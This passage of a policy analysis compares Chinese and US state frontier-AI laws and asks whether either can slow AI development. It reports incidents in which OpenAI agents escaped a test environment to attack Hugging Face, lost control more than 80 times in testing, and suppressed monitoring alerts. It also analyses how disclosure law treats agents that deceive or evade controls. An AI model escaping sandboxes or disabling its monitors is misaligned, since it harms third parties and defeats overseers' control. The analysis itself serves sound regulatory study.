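The case for one national rule assumes that federal officials would use their powers. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act contains some of the same duties, including incident reporting. An administration that opposed those duties in Utah might well decline to pause a model.

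A federal pause would slow AI, but it would not act as a check on the federal government. If Congress created the power to impose a pause and also barred the states from acting, the country could have a stronger legal power to slow AI but nobody outside Washington able to act when federal officials chose not to.

The federal government may also lack the capacity to oversee AI. Butler, the director of EPIC, questioned at the December panel whether existing agencies have the necessary expertise and coordination.

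The argument from safety also doesn't require Congress to override stricter state laws. Federal auditors could inspect a developer that also files incident reports in New York. Trahan's November revisions would leave state laws in place where they are more protective, so one of the argument's main proponents no longer thinks it requires a limit on how strict state laws can be. Congress made a similar compromise when it wrote national rules for food labels, which it let states enforce but not change.

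The best reason for a federal ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules, is that it helps a bill win political support from companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress tends to pass laws with ceilings when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. Companies then accept strict federal duties in exchange for relief from state rules. A floor, which lets states set stricter rules, gives companies less relief and less reason to support the bill.

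### If Congress never acts

Both arguments compare existing state laws with a national rule that Congress has not passed, and Congress could block state laws without passing one. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, the ten-year freeze that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have displaced a very broad category of state law and "replaced it with nothing". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, likes the idea of strong federal legislation, but says in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that states must keep their power to legislate until it exists.

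A national rule may take a while. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, expected a Democratic House to refuse any bill that broadly preempts the states, and thought Trump was unlikely to sign one that doesn't. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, thought Congress might still agree to preemption limited to safety testing. That would leave state laws on deepfakes and chatbots in place but displace state rules on frontier models, which states would have to rely on to slow AI development.

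Supporters of a national rule also have reason to act soon. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder as states pass more differing laws. But on food labels and car emissions, industry pushed for national rules only after several states had begun to write their own. Freezing state AI laws first would remove much of the pressure that makes companies ask for a federal law. This objection is strong against a moratorium but weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would impose federal duties in the same statute that displaced the states' rules.

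## The case that the two systems differ less than they seem

Supporters of a federal AI law want the federal government to be able to hold back a dangerous model. China's central government already has roughly that power. Since 2023, companies there have had to test public chatbots and register them with the government before release. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent shut down companion features in their chatbots as a new national rule came into force.

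Sceptics about American federalism say that US states are a weak check on AI, because their frontier laws mostly make developers disclose information, carry light penalties, and come from governments that also subsidise the industry. They also say that China's central officials have stronger means of slowing AI and can use them faster than a federation can. If both claims are right, China may be better at slowing AI than the US, even though its provinces provide no such check.

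Much of the evidence for the second claim comes from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He uses it to make a different argument, that the United States could regulate AI without losing to China.

### Registration before release

The Communist Party began regulating AI seriously in 2021, first targeting recommendation algorithms and then deepfakes. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the rule with the most impact came in 2023 and covers generative AI. The rule's main purpose was to stop models used by the public from producing content that breaks China's censorship rules.

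A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to file the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, according to the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* says the provincial filing applies to services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", meaning those that could influence what people think or help them organise.

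Before release, the company must ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90%. The company also screens its training data in a similar way. Regulators review the results, and the company waits for their approval. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a separate registration with the local office.

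China added 446 generative AI services to its national register in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total reached 796 by the end of February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records another 72 in March and April, for a total of about 868. These numbers exclude services that regulators rejected and companies that gave up, so they don't measure how strict the process is. But a system that approves more than thirty services a month is probably not holding back the whole industry.

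The rule did hold companies back at first. Sheehan reports that some waited several months for approval, and that others moved from generative AI to industrial uses of AI after looking at the requirements. The rule therefore affected development as well as release, since a company has less reason to build a chatbot it may not be able to offer. The waits became less of a problem as regulators met with companies and learned how the models worked, and Sheehan now considers enforcement far more streamlined.

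The CAC also looks for companies that skip the process. A national campaign in 2025 began with unregistered models, and penalties around the country mostly concerned harmful content and missing filings, according to Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025*. Since 1 January 2026, under the revised Cybersecurity Law, companies can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if neglecting their cybersecurity duties has especially severe consequences. The law also gives regulators more scope to suspend a company's operations, according to Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million*.

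### Ethics review of research

The filing rules apply once a company wants to offer something to the public. On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued measures that apply earlier, while a project is still in the research stage. The measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, public order, and life and health. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full translation.

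Any company or university doing such work must set up an ethics committee or hire an outside review centre. The project's leader submits a plan describing the algorithms, data sources, tests and expected uses, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members, including experts in technology, ethics and law, then meet to consider it. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. They must generally look at an approved project again within a year, and can suspend or end it if the risks have changed.

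Three kinds of project need a second review by a panel of experts that the government organises:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

The panel also has 30 days. If the project goes ahead, the committee must generally review it every six months.

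On paper, this is the closest thing China has to a brake on training. The committee must check whether users can control a system and intervene in how it runs, so it could stop a company from training a model it thought nobody could control. But the committee is usually part of the company. The measures require companies to ensure it can work independently, though its members might still hesitate to stop their employer's most valuable project.

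Article 26 also weakens the second review. A project may skip the expert panel if it already falls under the registration rules for generative AI and those rules include ethical requirements. The companies most likely to train a powerful general-purpose model also run public chatbots, so they may well qualify for the exemption.

The measures protect the party as well as the public. CSET's translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says committees must confirm that a technology endangers neither human lives nor the "Communist Party-led social order". A committee could approve a dangerous model and reject a harmless one that criticises the party.

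### Three months to close a product

The rule on companion chatbots is the best recent example of how fast Beijing can act. The CAC and four other agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. According to *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and European law, the rule covers services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Providers may not encourage emotional dependence, offer virtual partners to minors, or make it hard for users to leave. They must also carry out a security assessment when they launch a service, make major technical changes, or reach either one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

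Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion service on 30 June, and Alibaba's Qianwen closed its own on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data before it deleted their companions. By comparison, New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after Governor Hochul signed it.

The fines are too small to explain why such large companies complied so quickly. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which is roughly what New York can charge a developer for a month without a registration. Chinese regulators can also suspend a service and summon the company's legal representatives. The companies need the CAC's approval for future products, and this probably matters more to them than any fine.

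The closures were less drastic than they sound. ByteDance let Doubao's users move to Maoxiang, another of its apps, whose privacy policy says only that it "may" verify a user's age. The companies also kept their main chatbots and the models behind them. Beijing took only about three months to remove a popular feature from the market, but a company would lose far more if Beijing stopped it from training its next model.

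### The campaign of 2020 and 2021

Sceptics can point to Beijing's campaign against technology companies as an example of it imposing costs on that scale. On 3 November 2020 the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. The offering would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. That July the CAC opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York, and within days it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

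No American state could do anything similar to a company of that size in two days. A state attorney general would have to sue and then wait for a judge, and the company could appeal. Chinese companies can formally challenge regulators too, but one that fights the central government in court risks its relationship with every agency it depends on.

The campaign also ended when the leadership wanted growth again. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor now at the University of Southern California, wrote *High Wire*, a book about how China regulates its technology companies. An interview with her in The Wire China dates the crackdown from 2020 to 2022. According to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, she sees a pattern in which regulators are relaxed while an industry grows, suddenly become strict, and then relax again. She describes the relationship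 between the government and the companies as more symbiotic than adversarial.

If AI follows the same pattern, today's rules are a poor guide to how strict Beijing could become. Companies would get few warnings before the second phase, and the public would get little protection until then.

### How strict the rules are

Scholars disagree about how burdensome China's AI rules are. Sheehan says that China has had the world's "most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for the past four years. Zhang argued in 2023 that Chinese regulation would help the country's AI companies, at least in the short term. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she went further and wrote that recent national and local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection. She thinks they help the industry by showing companies what the government wants and by coordinating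 the people involved.

Sheehan and Zhang disagree partly about what to measure. Sheehan counts what companies have to do, such as vetting training data and running tests, while Zhang asks whether the rules protect people from harm. Both could be right, because a company can spend months teaching its chatbot to avoid forbidden political subjects without making it any safer for users.

They also wrote at different times. Zhang made these arguments before the ethics measures and the companion rule, which offer the public more than the earlier laws did. She also doesn't see Chinese law as simply lax. She rejected the conventional view that law hardly matters to China's technological development when commenting on the country's new five-year plan in Zhang, *Forum*.

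CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* describes China's AI rules as among the toughest in the world but their enforcement as lax, unless a company or its products challenge the Communist Party's control. This fits the penalties imposed in 2025, which mostly concerned content and filings.

Sheehan explains how the government could add so many rules without stopping the industry. Chinese officials call their method "small, fast, flexible". They write narrow rules for particular problems instead of one comprehensive law, reuse tools from earlier rules, and leave many details to technical standards that companies help write. This lets officials act soon after a problem appears and also gives companies a say in what the rules will cost them.

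China's results offer little evidence that its rules slowed AI much. When the 2023 rule took effect, China's best models were far behind America's, and Chinese companies have largely caught up since. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) concludes that the rules did not dramatically slow innovation. Nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without them, and Sheehan thinks that money, researchers and computing power matter much more than policy. But anyone who cites the rules as proof that China restrains AI has to explain why the industry did so well under them.

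China's rules also get stricter and looser over time. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025) in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, since 2017 officials have tightened control when they felt confident about China's technology and economy, and loosened it to pursue growth when they feared falling behind. If so, control would be weakest during a close race with the United States, when developers would be most tempted to neglect safety.

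### Whether the rules reach dangerous models

Most of China's AI rules address different dangers than the US state frontier laws do. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers worry about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, psychological dependence and social unrest. He adds that Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones and think AI that can rapidly improve itself is still a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree.

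The registration rules therefore leave a large gap. Suppose a company trained a model that could help design a pathogen and used it only in its own laboratories. The company would have no public service to register. New York's law, by contrast, can cover a frontier model that nobody outside the company uses. China's ethics measures might apply to the company's research, because it could endanger life and health. But the model doesn't clearly belong to any of the three categories that require review by outside experts, so the company's own committee might make the final decision.

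A sceptic can fairly reply that Beijing already has a system for testing and approving AI models. Its regulators have staff who test models, companies are used to waiting for approval, and officials often apply existing tools to new problems. Regulators could add questions about pathogens to the tests far more easily than Congress could create a licensing system. Knowing what to test for may be harder, since Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States.

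Beijing has begun to give these dangers more attention. In September 2026 it published the third version of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, according to Enikos' *Κίνα*, a Greek article that relays the Guardian's reporting. The framework describes risks and ways to address them, but it doesn't require companies to seek approval.

A proposal from October 2026 would have more force. China's commerce and science ministries want companies to get a licence before they export the core technology of a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training). The rule would cover any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. The computing threshold is nearly the same as California's, but no released Chinese model had reached it by 20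 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth as much computing. Four had passed the parameter threshold.

Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would also ban the export of AI that is very good at cyberattacks, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the ministries announced the draft. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

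Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so an export licence requirement could delay releases. The ministries plan to license such releases automatically, and Colville expects them to monitor more than they obstruct, though he notes that they could later use the system to delay or block a release. A company could still train the model and offer it inside China, so the proposal does much less to control whether the technology is built than who gets it.

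### Whether Beijing's brake is a check

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can slow AI down, but it can't act as a check on the central government because it is part of that government. It can stop Alibaba from releasing a chatbot, for example, but it can't stop the leadership from deciding that Alibaba should release one.

A sceptic might answer that this is only a matter of definition, since it may not matter whether an order to slow dangerous AI comes from a ministry or an independent legislature. That is a good answer as long as the leadership wants to slow down. But a check matters when the leadership wants to speed up, and in 2026 there were signs that China's leadership wanted to.

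In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown and for continued American restrictions on chip sales to China. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing saw such calls as an attempt to lock in America's lead. But Chinese opinion is less uniform than the official response. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright.

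President Trump has been reluctant to slow AI down for similar reasons. He cancelled an order on testing new models hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The version he signed in June 2026 set up voluntary government tests thirty days before release. China's tests are mandatory, so its central government has the stronger means of slowing AI down. But if both leaders decided to go faster, New York could still enforce the RAISE Act, while no Chinese body would be independent enough to resist Beijing.

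Relying on one decision-maker is also risky when the leadership means well but doesn't see the danger. According to a summary of Zhang's work, top policymakers under China's command-and-control approach may recognize the harms of AI too late to reverse them. Zhang (2023) also warned that protecting large technology firms from accountability could entrench their dominance.

Beijing could probably slow China's whole AI industry sooner than the American states could slow theirs, if China's leaders became convinced they had to. They could reverse that decision just as quickly, without asking a legislature. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, had to pass a new statute to weaken their AI law, and the laws in California and New York stayed in place.

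## Whether the state frontier laws slow AI development

The laws in California, New York and Illinois are hard to repeal, but they work as a check only if they change what developers do. California's and New York's laws give no official the power to approve a model before release or to stop a company from training one. Illinois's law follows the same basic template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

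### What developers have to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the oldest of the three laws and took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who starts training a frontier model counts as a "frontier developer" and has a few basic duties, but most of the other duties apply only to large frontier developers.

SB 53 requires little before training. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The company chooses both the danger thresholds and the safeguards. The framework must also cover how the company reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, but the law requires no such review before training. New York will also require its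 registration form. Illinois will require a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, giving the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The company never has to wait for the state to read the report, because it can publish it on release day. It can also put the information in a system card, the document in which developers describe a new model's tests and limits. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently. Developers had therefore begun much of the work needed to comply before the law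 passed.

The duty most likely to slow a company down is the duty to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer had promised not to release any model that could help make a pathogen until outside testers had checked its safeguards. If it released one without that check, California's attorney general could sue, because SB 53 makes the voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer could also drop the promise, and it would have 30 days to publish the new framework and explain the change. A developer in a hurry can therefore avoid the delay fairly easily, while a cautious competitor that leaves its promise in place takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids.

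Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk they find in their own use of their models, including unreleased ones. California lets the company choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

California gives a frontier developer 15 days after a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's general deadline is 72 hours from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company cannot delay reporting by putting off a formal conclusion. Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires reports to both its emergency agency and its attorney general, according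 to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

California's and New York's laws require both large and smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but they fine only large ones for failing to do so. Neither law would fine a start-up for hiding an incident if it had raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model but sold very little.

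| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Regular summaries |
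| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | No retaliation against safety staff; anonymous channel at large developers | None in the act | Protection for employees and confidential channels |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; also $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million, then $3 million |
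| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The figures for Illinois's fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The state's main addition is that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor might discover that a company skipped a test its framework promised, but a company with a weak framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

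California addressed AI auditors in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to recognise private organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 as a plan to register AI auditors. Better auditors would make the companies' reports more trustworthy, but they would not give the state a say over releases.

New York adds a specialised regulator, the DIGIT office in the Department of Financial Services, which runs the registration portal and receives the incident reports. The office can write rules, and the New York State Senate's final text lets it consider further reporting and publication duties, such as what a company must disclose after an incident. It can therefore demand more information without waiting for the legislature. Nothing in the text suggests that it could delay a release.

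California and Illinois also prevent their own cities from going further, with support from legislators who object when Congress tries to override state law. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco can't write its own catastrophic-risk rules for OpenAI, which is based there. Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state.

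Only a handful of models pass the computing threshold for these laws today, but analysts expect about 30 to pass it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### How the states gave up the power to stop a release

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm, and the attorney general could have sought an injunction to enforce this ban. The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

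Newsom then convened a working group, which in June 2025 recommended transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 followed that advice. It dropped SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, its shutdown requirement and the power to seek an injunction. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and the law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), described SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law.

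New York removed similar powers from its bill in about nine months. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, for example through the creation of a biological or chemical weapon.

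Hochul agreed to sign only after a rewrite. She opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators won back a few stronger provisions. The final act has a shorter reporting deadline and larger fines for repeat violations than California's law. The registration requirement and the fees that fund the regulator were in neither the California law nor earlier versions of the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the final act dropped the release ban, and the attorney general can sue under it only for money.

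MultiState also notes that the legislature removed a requirement for outside audits before it passed the bill. Illinois brought audits back the following year. The later laws have therefore become stricter about checking what companies do, but no state has restored the power to stop a release.

How much the states lost depends on who would have judged the risk. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* described New York's ban as covering models that "the developer determines" would be too dangerous. On that reading, the ban would have applied only to a company that released a model it had itself judged too dangerous. Hunton's summary doesn't include that limit, and under its version the attorney general could have argued that a company had misjudged the risk. Even then, New York would have had to go to court after the company announced a release, whereas Chinese regulators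 can withhold approval for a public chatbot.

The ban could still have led a cautious company to delay a release and collect more evidence, because its lawyers would have had to ask whether they could defend the release in court. Under the final laws, the lawyers mainly have to check whether the company has published its assessments and followed its own rules.

California also has a strong financial reason not to slow its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report which found that the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Budget projections suggest the money helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before that money arrived, and the state now has much more to lose from a strict law than it did.

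### Applying the laws to the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of the reporting rules because SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers the law is meant to address. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had made them less likely to refuse. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

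Only California's law was in force. New York defines a critical safety incident in the same words and Illinois tracks California's definitions closely, so the result should be much the same if something similar happens in 2027. To count, an incident must fit at least one of these descriptions:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
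- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of injuries, which rules out both descriptions that require one. The description about catastrophic risk probably doesn't apply either. It covers unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one appears to have fallen far short of the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

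That leaves deception. The agents certainly got around a control, since the test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that the attack showed no increase in risk, because it called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now work around technical safeguards.

OpenAI could also argue that the agents broke through a barrier without deceiving anyone. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue" because they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them, with a faulty measure of success. On this account, they may have treated the test environment as one more obstacle to a high score. If so, it would be hard to say that the law's requirement of "deceptive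 techniques" against OpenAI was met.

OpenAI's other, weaker argument would be that the attack happened during an evaluation. The exception covers tests designed to draw out the deception itself, but OpenAI was measuring whether its models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive the people running them.

So it is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the year's most widely discussed AI safety incident. If it did, and if it discovered the incident on 20 July, California's deadline was 4 August. The 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois would have required a report by 23 July. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, before either deadline, so the laws would not have brought the news out sooner.

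It is also unclear whether OpenAI filed a report with California. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so neither Hugging Face nor a journalist could obtain one through a records request. Officials might not have learned much even from a timely report. The form calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

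An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have fitted the attack much better. According to the National Law Review, it counted the critical failure of technical or administrative controls and the unauthorised use of a frontier model as safety incidents. OpenAI's test environment was a technical control that failed. When New York adopted California's definition, it narrowed both what companies have to report and what they may release.

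A later, less famous event may be a clearer case under the current laws. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Interference with monitoring is close to what the deception rule describes, and a company can't easily call its ordinary use of agents an evaluation. A lawyer would still have to show that the agents' methods were deceptive and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

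According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of those cases. Its definition of a reportable incident makes sense if the purpose is to tell the state about disasters and serious attempts at deception, but it works badly as an early warning system because it excludes most near misses without injuries.

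### Fines and lawsuits

A $1 million fine is small for these companies. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is about 34 minutes of revenue. If delaying a model by one day cost Anthropic 1% of that day's revenue, the loss would be about $1.3 million, more than California's maximum fine for one violation.

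The pressure on a company is slightly greater than the comparison suggests, because one decision can lead to several violations, and a finding that the company misled the public about catastrophic risk could drive customers away. The company would still weigh a capped fine against the advantage of releasing before a competitor.

California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but he based the case on older laws. He brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. In the other, he alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a considerable number of people. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because violating another statute can count as an unlawful business practice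 under the Unfair Competition Law.

The fines under the Unfair Competition Law are even smaller. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total would be $400,000 if a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, though a judge might count differently.

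The older laws are attractive because they also allow remedies other than fines. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models and to give up any profits from the conduct. Apart from its whistleblower rules, SB 53 provides only for fines against developers. An order requiring OpenAI to prove that its test environments were secure before it ran more tests would slow its work far more than SB 53's publication duties do. SB 53 still allows suits under the older laws because it adds to a company's duties under other laws rather than replacing them.

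OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to the complaint quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is true, it shows significant limits in SB 53. The law had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened, yet the state's attorney general still didn't have a full list of incidents four months later.

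A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. The complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also seeks an injunction under the older law. The groups could not have collected SB 53's fines, because only the attorney general can.

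California is adding staff for this kind of work. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He has also shown that the state will act against one of its most valuable companies despite the tax revenue at stake. California may therefore be more willing to slow AI through its attorney general's office than through its frontier law.

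### The pauses that companies announced

None of the three laws appears to have delayed the release of a model. The clearest slowdowns of 2026 came from the companies' own decisions. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after another agent got past its network controls. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

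These pauses lasted for weeks and affected training as well as release, which is more than any state law required. But they were not brakes in the sense used here, because no government imposed them. The companies chose what to pause and could decide when to resume, and a competitor that saw the danger differently could carry on.

State law may have had some indirect influence on the pauses. A coalition of state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI in June, so the company knew it was under investigation. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to show a future judge that it took the danger seriously. SB 53 also makes it risky for a company to ignore its published framework. However, the companies attributed the pauses to their own security problems, and they would have had strong reasons to fix those without any state law, since customers don't want to buy agents that attack other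 businesses.

On 4 September the sponsors of the state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, with third parties verifying compliance. They said the framework should not replace government action, but that progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", as quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They would have had much less reason to ask for a private agreement if their laws already let states set the pace of AI development.

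### Whether disclosure leads to stronger action

Defenders of the laws can answer that it is too early to judge them by whether they cause delays. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a first stage, in which structured transparency builds the evidence for later regulation without halting AI development. When legislators wrote these laws, they knew little about what happened inside AI companies. A badly designed release ban could have stopped useful models and missed dangerous ones, and it would have given the companies a much better case for asking Congress to override it.

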